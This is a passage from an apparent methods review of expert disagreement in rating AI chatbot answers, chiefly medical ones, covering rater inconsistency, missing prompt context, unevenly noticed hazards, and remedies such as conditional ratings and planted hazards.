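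Next they tried to predict splits from surface features, such as answer length and the number of qualifying words. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen split case above a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Surface features gave an AUC of 0.58. A numerical representation of the full text gave 0.485, no better than guessing.

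These results are poor, but even an ideal predictor would have an AUC well below 1, because whether two particular physicians disagree depends partly on chance. Suppose half the cases have a 5% chance of disagreement and half have a 40% chance, for an average of 22.5%. A model that gave every case its correct probability would still have an AUC of only 0.75. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that disagreement is unpredictable in principle, but they are too low for anyone to rely on these features to pick out the cases that need extra raters.

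Answer quality predicted disagreement better. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. They split on 38.5% of cases where quality, measured by their pass rate, was below 50%, but on only 1.9% of cases where it was above 94%.

Part of this pattern is mechanical, because the same judgements determine both the pass rate and the splits. Two physicians who each have a 50% chance of passing an answer will split half the time, while two who each have a 95% chance will split less than 10% of the time. When Borgohain and Mariathas recalculated each answer's quality without the case they were predicting, the share of variation that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. They consider the remaining effect real but warn that some overlap may persist. It is therefore sensible to expect disagreement on borderline answers, but a pass rate from two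 physicians is a poor way to identify them.

### Outlier raters

Unusual raters caused little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven outlier physicians, and removing their votes lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in leniency account for 0.0043 of the 0.11 variance within cases, or about 4%, so even if all 186 physicians had been equally lenient, the split rate would have fallen by less than one point.

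On a small panel, one rater can change the result. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025), four clinicians checked the medical specialties that an AI model had assigned to patients' diagnoses. One clinician called 9.15% of the assignments incorrect, while the other three averaged 0.68%. The clinicians worked in pairs on shared cases, and the strict clinician's apparent partner called no assignments incorrect, so harder cases are unlikely to explain the difference. The published error rate was 2.63%, but it would have been about a quarter of that without the strict clinician.

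Strictness can also depend on the level of the scale. Another of the four clinicians rated 68.94% of assignments fully correct, compared with 82% to 94% for the others, but rated only 1.02% incorrect. A single leniency figure for each rater would not show this difference between levels.

An unusual rater may still be right. Gaber and colleagues attribute the difference to experience and individual judgement, but the strict clinician may have noticed errors that the others overlooked. Before excluding anyone, researchers should examine the items that produced the difference, and they should publish the result with and without that rater. An outlier test based on averages will also miss a rater who is far too strict on some cases and far too lenient on others.

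### Repeat ratings

HealthBench can't show how much of its disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent, because no physician judged the same case twice. A single judgement could reflect a settled opinion or a passing lapse. Adding more physicians per case would not help, since their judgements would be ambiguous in the same way. Only repeat ratings by the same person can separate the two, and Borgohain and Mariathas make collecting them their first priority for future work.

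They guess that inconsistency makes up 20% to 40% of the remainder. They base this on a study of pathologists who re-read breast biopsies and, for one borderline diagnosis, agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Dlugos and colleagues review a survey in which surgeons answered questions about the same 19 test cases at two times. On 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the responses reversed.

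A few recent studies have collected repeat ratings of AI outputs. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, had three physicians compare answers from different models, then compare them again two weeks later without seeing their earlier choices. About 83% of the choices stayed the same. Smyth and Tsichlaki (2026), in *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions*, waited four weeks and then repeated the scoring of 20 chatbot answers about jaw surgery. Outside medicine, Granqvist and colleagues slipped five duplicate questions into the set they gave to chemistry researchers.

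In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians repeat some of their ratings of how urgent patients' home readings were, such as blood pressure. The task was similar to rating AI outputs in that the clinicians chose among four levels and had no answer key. Their consistency across repeat ratings ranged from 55% to 95%.

Comparing how much raters disagree with themselves and with one another gives a rough share for inconsistency. For percentages, divide the rate of self-disagreement by the rate of disagreement between raters. For coefficients, the equivalent is:

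share due to inconsistency = (1 − same-rater coefficient) ÷ (1 − between-rater coefficient)

| Study | Same rater | Different raters | Rough share due to inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocaman and colleagues | ICC 0.93, 0.65 and 0.60 | ICC 0.08 (factuality) | 30% |
| Kim and colleagues | 75.8% | 59.7% | 60% |
| Granqvist and colleagues | weighted kappa 0.69 | weighted kappa 0.59 | 76% |
| Smyth and Tsichlaki | kappa 0.69 (accuracy) | kappa 0.81 (accuracy) | over 100% |

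None of these shares is precise. Smyth and Tsichlaki's result could occur if their second rater was much more consistent than the first, but with only 20 answers, it could also be due to chance. The chemistry figure is based on five questions. Kocaman and colleagues work for the company that built two of the three models they compared, and their between-rater figure covers one criterion and one pair of models. Their physicians could also answer "neutral" or "none", which don't fit naturally on the numerical scale that an ICC requires.

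Kim and colleagues appear to have shown each repeated reading five times, and their 75.8% may be the share of readings that received the same grade every time. If so, two grades from the same clinician for the same reading matched more than 75.8% of the time, and inconsistency accounts for less than 60% of the disagreement.

Together, the studies suggest that inconsistency accounts for a substantial part of expert disagreement, but they don't settle whether it accounts for most of it. If two physicians disagree because their ratings are inconsistent, either might have voted the other way on another day, and more ratings will bring the average closer to their usual view. If they disagree because of settled opinions, more ratings will mainly show more accurately how opinion is divided.

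A rater's scores can be consistent without being dependable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated scores from AI graders. Each grader nearly reproduced its own scores, with an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 once differences between graders and between wordings of the instructions counted as error. Scoring everything five times with the same grader raised it to 0.78, while one score from each of three graders raised it to 0.87. The same logic applies to people, so having raters repeat their scoring is useful for measuring inconsistency but is a poor substitute for adding raters.

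Researchers who want repeat ratings should hide them among new items and wait long enough for raters to forget their first scores. *CLEVER* waited two weeks and the jaw surgery study waited four, and both are reasonable intervals. When raters compare two outputs, swapping the order makes the repeat harder to recognise. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this, and no repeat rating moved by more than one point on a 5-point scale. If a rater's true rate of self-agreement is 80%, 20 repeats could easily give anything from 62% to 98%, while 100 repeats would usually give between 72% and 88%. Five raters repeating 20 items each would provide 100 repeats, which is enough for a usable average across the panel but not for judging any one rater.

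## Missing context in the prompt

Missing information in the prompt was one of the few features that predicted disagreement in HealthBench. A prompt has missing context when it leaves out a fact that would change the right score. Someone might ask about a landlord's notice without naming their state, or about a child's medicine without giving the child's weight. The rater then has to assume something about the user to choose a score.

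### How imagined users produce disagreement

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to fast for 24 hours. The chatbot says yes, as long as they drink plenty of water and end the fast with a light meal. This is reasonable advice for a healthy adult. For someone on insulin it is dangerous, because the insulin keeps lowering their blood sugar while they aren't eating. Two doctors score the answer for safety on a 5-point scale, where 5 means no foreseeable harm:

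| Rater | Score if the user is healthy | Score if the user is on insulin | User the rater pictured | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 5 | 2 | Healthy adult | 5 |
| Diabetes specialist | 5 | 2 | Person on insulin | 2 |

The doctors agree about both users, but one gave a 5 and the other a 2. Someone who sees only the scores might conclude that one doctor is stricter, or that the two disagree about fasting.

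Dividing up the variance would not reveal that missing context caused the gap. The gap counts as a case-specific difference if the specialist always pictures someone on insulin, and as within-rater inconsistency if the specialist pictures a different user on another day.

Adding raters doesn't solve the problem either. If 80% of doctors picture the healthy adult, the mean score of a large panel will be close to 4.4 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2). That figure depends on whom the doctors imagine rather than on who asks the question. If 5% of the people who ask it take insulin, the average score across users is 4.85.

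Raters can also agree because they share an assumption. If both doctors had pictured the healthy adult, both would have given a 5, and nobody would have noticed that the prompt lacked an important fact.

### How far the right score depends on the user

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much facts about the user change a safety score. An AI model graded the same answers with and without a user profile. The answers came from three chatbots and covered health and personal finance. People with professional experience in those fields wrote the profiles for users at three levels of vulnerability.

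Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5 out of 7, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", in both health and finance. For moderately vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the health score by about a point and left the finance score about the same. For the least vulnerable users, financial advice scored slightly higher with the profile.

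Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, made a similar comparison using real conversations that ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated. In 5,657 of the health conversations, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier chat, such as a chronic illness. An AI model graded each of these conversations from 1 to 7, first without this information and then with it.

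Depending on the country, the information lowered the score of 34.3% to 41.3% of conversations and raised the score of 11.5% to 14.3%. Between 12.5% and 14.9% lost three points or more. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk. The risk rose most for fitness and lifestyle advice, which had looked like one of the safest topics.

Neither team checked the AI model's scores against experts' scores, and a model that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may be more likely to find danger. But random inconsistency can't explain why scores fell in the second study, because it would have raised about as many scores as it lowered. The two studies are reasonable evidence that the right score often depends on who is asking, though they don't show how often experts picture different people asking.

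### Missing information in HealthBench

The best evidence on experts comes from Borgohain and Mariathas, who used labels that physicians had agreed on for some of HealthBench's prompts. The labels distinguish reducible uncertainty, where the prompt lacks context or is ambiguously phrased, from irreducible uncertainty, where medical knowledge itself is uncertain. The prompts were labelled separately from the grading, so the labels don't depend on how the graders voted.

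| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Cases on which physicians split | Odds ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | Baseline |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of a split are the share of cases that split divided by the share that didn't. They were about 0.39 with reducible uncertainty (0.28 ÷ 0.72) and 0.15 with none (0.132 ÷ 0.868), which is where the ratio of 2.55 comes from. Medical uncertainty made almost no difference, though the interval is compatible with a small effect, with split rates from about 11% to 16%.

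Another set of labels recorded whether the prompt gave enough context. Physicians split on 35.3% of cases with too little context and 25.8% of cases with enough (3,230 cases in total, odds ratio 1.56).

*ClinAlign* (2026), which covers training health AI on clinicians' preferences, defines irreducible uncertainty differently, as uncertainty that only a test, a measurement or an in-person assessment can resolve. An unmeasured potassium level would count. Raters would still have to assume a level, so this uncertainty could divide them as much as any other missing fact.

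Borgohain and Mariathas report that the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. This figure measures how well the labels predict which cases physicians will disagree on. It is low because physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with reducible uncertainty and disagreed on some of the cases without it.

Missing information could still matter a good deal. If the split rate for cases with reducible uncertainty fell from 28.0% to 13.2%, about 31% of the splits in these 8,526 cases would disappear. But this estimate is generous, because it assumes missing information causes the entire difference.

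### Other explanations for the HealthBench result

Physicians may have judged the three groups of prompts on different criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas's comparison does not adjust for this. The physicians graded 34 criteria with only 30 different wordings, perhaps because each criterion belongs to one kind of prompt and some wordings recur across kinds. A single criterion's split rate typically differs from the average by about eight percentage points, judging by how much of the variation in disagreement the criterion explains. A different mix of criteria could account for a good part of the 15-point gap.

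The groups seem to come from the same HealthBench theme, hedging, which covers whether answers express uncertainty appropriately. Their combined split rate is 19.2%, the same as the rate for that theme. So the gap between the groups probably doesn't come from comparing different themes.

A more serious problem would arise if physicians applied the criterion of whether an answer asked for missing details only to prompts that lacked them. Two physicians can picture the same user and still disagree about how many questions the chatbot should have asked. The extra disagreement on those prompts would then come from the criterion, not from physicians imagining different users, and adding the missing facts would remove the need for the questions they were judging.

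Answer quality is another possible explanation. If chatbots do worse on incomplete prompts, more of their answers will be borderline. Two physicians who each have a 93% chance of passing an answer will disagree 13% of the time, and two who each have an 83% chance will disagree 28% of the time, so a ten-point drop in the pass rate would be enough to produce the whole gap.

Comparing the groups only on identically worded criteria would deal with the first of these problems. A better test is to add the missing fact and have raters score the same answer again.

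### Experiments that add the missing fact

No experiment with experts appears to have done this. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) came closest, but it recruited its raters from the public. The study took incomplete or open-ended questions, such as whether coffee is good for you, and used AI models to write follow-up questions and answers that supplied details, such as whether the user has high blood pressure. Three people then chose between two responses to each original question. Some raters saw the details and others did not.

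When the answers stayed the same, showing raters the details increased their agreement with the majority choice by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on which AI models had written the answers. None of these increases was statistically significant, but with only 100 questions per pair of models, an effect of a few points would have been hard to detect. AI graders showed significant increases of 7.8 to 10.6 points.

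The added facts may not explain all of the increase in agreement, because raters who saw them also had to check both answers against each fact before choosing, and this checking could have increased agreement by itself. The facts also made raters somewhat less likely to justify their choice by surface qualities such as style. Without facts about the user, some raters may judge an answer by how well it reads, which is another way missing context can cause disagreement.

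Researchers could easily run an expert version by taking items with a wide spread, adding the missing fact, and having the same experts rescore the unchanged answers. They would also need a control group of wide-spread items rescored with nothing added, because wide spreads tend to shrink on a second scoring anyway. In the earlier example of raters who differ only by chance, two raters were at least three points apart on 4.5% of answers. If they rescored only those answers, they would be that far apart again on about 4.5% of them. Without the control group, the added fact would seem to have resolved nearly all the disagreement.

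### Adding facts to the prompt

The most direct remedy is to add the missing facts to the prompt. Only facts that would change the score are worth adding, but an expert has to identify them, and there may be many. AI models agreed on an average of 9.3 important follow-up questions for each question that Malaviya and colleagues used.

Adding a few facts about the user to a prompt may not provide enough context. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five such facts to each prompt and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the average score from an AI grader that had the user's profile rose from about 3 to nearly 4, but it was still about a point lower than when the grader had no profile. Scores did not differ significantly between adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant and adding the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, though the two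 lists overlapped heavily.

Researchers also have to decide whether to give the new facts only to the raters or to the chatbot as well. If only the raters get them, the answer stays the same, and the score reflects how well a general answer suits a particular user. If the chatbot gets them too, it will write a new answer, and the old ratings no longer apply.

Giving the missing details to the AI models as well as the raters can change which system raters prefer. When Malaviya and colleagues gave the details only to raters, the raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 51% to 41%. When the models had the details too, raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%.

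### Recording assumptions

Asking raters to write down their assumptions takes less work. In the fasting example, notes of "healthy adult" from one rater and "takes insulin" from another would explain the three-point gap. But the notes don't reduce the disagreement, and someone has to read them.

Raters may also be unaware of their assumptions, or may think of one afterwards to justify their score, so it is better to ask about assumptions before they score. A form with boxes for age, pregnancy and current medicines would make the notes easier to compare, but it could change the scores by reminding raters of dangers they hadn't considered. None of the studies above tested this remedy, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

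### Scoring each plausible user

With conditional ratings, raters score an answer separately for each plausible user. Both doctors would give the fasting answer a 5 for a healthy adult and a 2 for someone on insulin, so their apparent disagreement would disappear. Any remaining difference in their scores would reflect a real disagreement about the same user.

The number of ratings needed rises quickly. If five raters score each of 200 answers for three different users, they give 3,000 ratings instead of 1,000. Four yes-or-no facts about a user define 16 different users. Kempermann and colleagues warn that covering a vast number of users and scenarios may be impractical, and suggest starting with highly vulnerable people in high-stakes situations. Researchers could also ask for a second score only when a rater thinks a plausible change in the user would move the score by two points or more.

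An AI grader could score answers for the extra users more cheaply, but it may be reliable for some facts about users and not others. Malaviya and colleagues had people and an AI model rate how relevant the same answers were to different groups of users. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.65 for age groups but only 0.28 for economic circumstances.

### Allowing "cannot judge"

Researchers can also let raters answer "cannot judge". Without this option, two physicians who both think the verdict depends on who the user is must each choose pass or fail. If they choose at random, they will disagree half the time despite holding the same view.

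*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives to this forced choice, which are adding a "maybe" option and letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. On a 5-point scale, marking every reasonable score preserves more information than "cannot judge", because a doctor could mark both 2 and 5 for the fasting answer.

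Guerdan and colleagues tested their approach on ratings of toxic online comments. Researchers using the standard method to choose an AI grader would have picked one that performed 34% worse than one chosen with a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. These weren't expert ratings, but experts face the same problem when they have to choose one option.

Raters can misuse a "cannot judge" option to avoid difficult items. Suppose two raters disagree on 20 of 100 items. If they mark 15 of those 20 "cannot judge" and the researchers drop them, the disagreement rate falls from 20% to about 6% (5 of 85), although the raters agree on no more items than before. Raters who choose this option should therefore have to name the missing fact, and researchers should publish how often raters chose it.

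### When the answer should ask a question

Adding missing facts to the prompt can defeat the purpose of an evaluation, because real users often leave facts out. If the prompt states that the user takes insulin, for example, the evaluation can test whether the chatbot recognises that fasting is dangerous for them, but not whether it recognises that it should ask. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) calls this second skill essential for safe responses. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, 594 of the benchmark's 5,000 conversations test whether the chatbot recognises missing information and seeks clarification.

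A good answer to an incomplete prompt can also prevent disagreement. When urgency depends on missing details, *ClinAlign* recommends asking targeted questions and explaining which warning signs call for urgent care. In the fasting example, the chatbot could ask whether the user takes insulin or other diabetes medicine, and say that anyone who does should speak to a doctor before fasting. That answer would be safe for both users, so the two doctors could give it the same score even if they pictured different users. A wide spread of scores on an incomplete prompt may therefore mean that the chatbot should have asked a question. In that case "cannot judge" is the wrong response, because raters can mark the answer down for not asking.

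Physicians often disagree about whether a chatbot asked for enough context. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, they split on 30.0% of cases in HealthBench's context-seeking theme, the highest rate of its seven themes. They may disagree about which questions were necessary, or about whether the chatbot should give some advice before asking. Naming the missing fact in the criterion would probably reduce disagreement. For example, "asks whether the user takes diabetes medicine" is more specific than "asks for missing context".

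The right remedy depends on what the evaluation is for. Completed prompts work for testing how accurately a chatbot answers questions about fasting and insulin. For testing how well it serves the public, it is better to leave the prompts as users write them and score how the chatbot handles the missing context. Conditional ratings are most useful where a wrong assumption could seriously harm someone.

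In either case, raters should see everything the chatbot had access to. In the high-risk conversations Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already disclosed the relevant fact, in the same conversation or an earlier one. If a chatbot can draw on earlier chats but the rater sees only the latest prompt, the rater will think a fact was missing when the chatbot actually had it and failed to use it.

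## Hazards that only some raters notice

Even when every rater pictures the same user, some may miss a hazard that they would have counted if someone had pointed it out. Suppose the surgeon in the ibuprofen example gave the answer a 5 without thinking about the kidneys. The 5 reflects the surgeon's opinion of the dose and the wording, not of the kidney risk. Averaging it with the kidney specialist's 1 treats the two scores as conflicting opinions about the kidney risk, though only the specialist had considered it.

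A rater has to notice a hazard before judging how bad it is. If only one or two raters notice it, their low scores may be the only sign of the danger in the panel's ratings. Those raters may also be mistaken, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Panel size and detection

Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of noticing a hazard, independently of the others. All three members of a panel will miss it 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so at least one will notice it 66% of the time. At least two of the three will notice it only 22% of the time. The last column of this table covers answers without a hazard, and assumes that each rater has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm:

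| Raters | At least one notices the hazard | A majority notices it | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 16% | 23% |
| 9 | 96% | 10% | 37% |

A larger panel finds more hazards, but a majority vote leaves out those that only a minority of raters noticed. Adding raters makes a majority more likely to notice a hazard only when each rater notices it more than half the time. If each rater notices it 70% of the time, a majority will notice it 78% of the time on a panel of three and 84% of the time on a panel of five.

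Trusting every alarm also flags many harmless answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a hazard and five raters read them all. At least one rater notices the hazard in about 83 of the 100, but at least one also raises a false alarm on about 204 of the 900 harmless answers, so only 29% of the flagged answers are dangerous. A majority vote would flag about 17 answers, nearly all of them dangerous, and miss the other 84 hazards. An alarm from one rater is therefore enough reason to look at an answer again, but not to fail it. Using the panel's worst score has the same weakness, because one rater's false alarm can fail a harmless answer.

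### How often experts overlook problems

Researchers can measure detection by planting errors and counting how many each expert finds. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve radiologists this way. They checked 100 Chinese hospital reports, half of which contained a total of 64 planted errors, such as "right" in place of "left". Radiologists had written the reports, but the task resembles checking an AI draft.

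The best reader found 94% of the errors and the worst 36%. Senior radiologists averaged 81% and residents 45%. The twelve readers raised false alarms on 2% to 8% of the reports, so the 5% in the table is realistic. Kappa between pairs of readers ranged from 0.02 to 0.66. Confusing left with right is an error by anyone's criteria, so differences in what the readers noticed explain the disagreement more simply than Shen and colleagues' suggestion that clinicians may apply different criteria for accuracy.

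These radiologists knew they were looking for errors. Experts who use an AI system's advice in their work may be less alert. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions that one group received, and that group scored significantly lower.

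Usability researchers call this kind of difference the evaluator effect. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators watch the same four videotaped test sessions and list the problems users ran into. Together they found 93 problems, of which 20% appeared on all four lists and 46% on only one. They agreed better on severe problems, but 22% of those still appeared on only one list.

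*The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found that both novice and experienced evaluators report different problems in the same interface. According to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, agreement between evaluators ranges from 5% to 65%. The size of the effect depends partly on who decides whether two differently worded reports describe the same problem, and a panel that lists hazards will also have to make that decision.

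The 1998 counts also show a weakness in the table above, which treats every hazard as equally easy to notice. On average, each of the four evaluators must have found about half of the 93 problems. If all the problems had been equally noticeable, only about 7% would have been found by all four evaluators and about 27% by just one. Both actual figures were much higher, so some problems were much easier to notice than others.

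Extra raters help less with obscure hazards. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of noticing half of the hazards and no chance of noticing the rest. The average is still 30%, but five raters together would notice only 49% of the hazards, compared with 83% if each rater had a 30% chance of noticing any given hazard. Adding more raters with the same training won't uncover hazards which that training doesn't cover.

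A rater from another field might notice a hazard that the others miss. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports a small pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Only the programmer noticed the flaw that would have let an attacker slip commands into the database. All three noticed the ethical problem, which involved surveillance, and one of the psychologists described it most fully. With three people this is only an illustration, but a majority vote would have dropped the database flaw.

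Pooling also helps AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many pooling adds.

### Why omissions are easy to miss

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. A rater can see a false statement on the page. To notice an omission, the rater has to know what the answer should contain and think of it without a prompt, as *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out. People may not think of omissions as errors. The interviewees in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) considered them only after the interviewer raised the subject. Yet omissions account for most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* (2025),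 a benchmark of medical advice from AI.

The evidence is strongest for AI graders. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, and asked AI models to score each note against a transcript of the consultation. A grader that guessed would score the flawed note lower half the time. Across eight grader setups, the models did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission.

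Evidence on people is more mixed. In a preliminary study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of AI summaries and, without help, found 50.4% of the omissions. But the radiologists in Shen and colleagues' study found omissions almost as often as other errors (62% and 66%). Many of those omissions were probably easier to spot than most, because a radiology report describes its findings and then summarises them. A reader can notice that a fracture is missing from the summary by comparing it with the findings above. A rater reading a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen has no second text to compare it with.

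Some omissions go unnoticed because experts don't consider the missing item important. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invented procedure in an audit of 50 AI drafts. Six physicians edited the draft with the invented procedure, and five of them removed the procedure. When the physicians wrote notes without the AI, they left out the same items as the AI in 21 of 36 notes. A rater who doesn't mark down an omission may have missed it or may think it trivial, and the only way to tell is to ask the rater.

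Omissions are easier to find with a list of things to check. Fox and colleagues had AI models list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. Their two best methods flagged 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 3% and 6% of complete notes. Detection was still poor, but rewording the instructions had achieved no usable detection. Expert raters could do something similar by writing down what a good answer must contain before they read the AI's answer.

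Clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study also found more omissions, without taking longer, when software highlighted source sentences that the summary seemed to have left out. The share of omissions that the clinicians identified themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, and the total was 79.0% when those highlighted by the software were included.

### Noticing a problem and judging it minor

A high score doesn't always mean the rater missed something. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in radiology reports, each meant to be clinically significant. Four radiologists, two per report, marked the errors they saw without knowing where the planted ones were. They logged more errors in the reports that contained more, and only three in 32 readings of reports with none. But of the invented findings they logged, they graded 71% as insignificant, because an extra finding is often harmless. Someone who saw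 only a lenient overall score could easily have concluded that the radiologists had missed the errors.

When raters are told about a problem, they don't have to notice it themselves, so any remaining disagreement is about judgement. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software picked out ten candidate omissions in each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians independently decided which were real. On average, both clinicians confirmed 2.84 of the ten, and only one confirmed another 2.80. They disagreed on 28% of the candidates, a kappa of about 0.43, even though both were shown every candidate. Pointing out a hazard will probably reduce disagreement on some items but leave much of it on others.

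### What discussion recovered in eye images

The clearest evidence that a majority can miss what one expert sees comes from a study of eye photographs, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). Three retina specialists graded 1,813 images for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, using five grades from no disease to the most advanced form. They first graded alone, then discussed every image on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus.

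The specialists finally graded 125 images as mild disease. On 58 of these, the majority had originally seen no disease. Since the specialists discussed only images on which they had disagreed, exactly one of the three must have graded each of these 58 as diseased before the discussion, and the other two then changed their minds. The same thing happened on 22 of the 144 images they finally graded as moderate. Overall, the discussion raised the majority's grade on 97 images and lowered it on 16.

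A reliability coefficient would not have revealed the problem. Weighted kappa between the majority's grades and the final grades was 0.91, because most eyes were healthy and most changes were by only one grade.

Krause and colleagues also compared the final grades with the majority grades of three general ophthalmologists. One retina specialist assigned a cause to each of the 193 disagreements. The most common cause, in 69 cases, was that the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 39 disagreements concerned whether a mark was real or an artefact such as dust on the lens, and 30 whether a mark was a microaneurysm or a small bleed. In both of these groups, the graders had typically seen the mark but interpreted it differently.

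The final grades are imperfect. The specialists never discussed images on which all three had missed the same thing, and a confident colleague may have talked the others into a finding that wasn't there. Krause and colleagues' tables don't count the findings that only one specialist made and the group rejected, so they can't show how often a lone specialist was wrong.

### Circulating a named hazard

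An expert panel can use the same idea without a meeting. In the first round, raters score alone and list each hazard with its exact location. For a false statement, they mark the sentence. For an omission, they write what is missing and why it matters. The radiologists in *RadMatch* tied 94.5% of the errors they logged to a particular line, so this is reasonable to ask of raters.

A coordinator then merges duplicates and sends every hazard to the whole panel, including those that only one rater listed. The coordinator removes the rater's name and score so that the others respond to the claim and not to a colleague's seniority. This also hides relevant expertise, and a warning about kidneys deserves more weight when it comes from a kidney specialist. Attaching a guideline or other source to the hazard gives raters a better reason to believe it than the rater's job title would.

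Everyone then scores the answer again, and the researchers keep both sets of scores. The ibuprofen panel might respond like this after reading that the answer fails to warn of sudden kidney injury:

| Rater | First score | Listed the hazard at first | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 4 | No | 2 |
| Emergency doctor | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5 | No | 2 |
| Kidney specialist | 1 | Yes | 1 |
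| Pharmacist | 2 | Yes | 2 |

The family doctor and the surgeon had missed the hazard. The emergency doctor had noticed it and still considers it minor for a few days' use, so the emergency doctor's 4 reflects a real disagreement with the kidney specialist. The family doctor also gave a 4, so the first scores didn't show that only one of the two had noticed the hazard.

If raters still disagree, researchers can repeat the process. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two retina specialists graded each image up to three times, and a senior specialist decided any case on which they still differed. Further rounds help less once the remaining disagreement is about judgement, because they give the raters no new information.

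The main risk of circulating hazards is that raters will accept false ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. An anonymous warning from a colleague may carry less authority than an AI system's suggestion, but it could have a similar effect.

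Researchers can test for this by circulating a few hazards they know to be false and telling raters in advance that some will be wrong. If scores fall as much after a false hazard as after a real one, the second round is measuring suggestibility. Researchers also need a control group of items that raters score again with nothing attached, as they do when testing added facts.

### Measuring detection with planted hazards

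Circulation can't help with a hazard that nobody on the panel noticed. To estimate how many hazards the whole panel misses, researchers can plant known hazards in some of the AI answers and record which raters list them. They should also include answers that experts have checked and found safe, to measure false alarms, and exclude the altered answers from the AI system's results.

If the panel as a whole lists 83% of the planted hazards, and the unaltered answers yield 25 hazards that hold up on review, the true number in those answers is probably about 30 (25 ÷ 0.83). This assumes that real hazards are as easy to notice as planted ones. They are often harder to notice, so 30 is more likely to be too low than too high. For example, one of Fox and colleagues' AI graders scored the flawed note lower in 94% of pairs when the researchers had constructed the errors, but in only 83% when physicians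 had curated them.

Planted hazards should also be serious enough that raters who notice them would mark the output down. *RadMatch* shows that experts may consider an error trivial even though the researchers planted it as serious. It is sensible to show each planned hazard to several experts beforehand and keep only those they agree are serious.

A rater who finds 6 of 20 planted hazards could have a true detection rate from about 12% to 54%. As with repeat ratings, a small set is therefore more useful for measuring the panel's average than for ranking its members, unless the members differ as much as Shen and colleagues' radiologists did. A rater's overall detection rate can also hide differences between types of hazard, as when a pharmacist finds nearly all drug interactions but few surgical risks, so it is better to plant several types and report the detection rate for each.

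### The surprisingly popular method

Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to use minority knowledge without asking anyone for reasons. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes the version for two possible answers.

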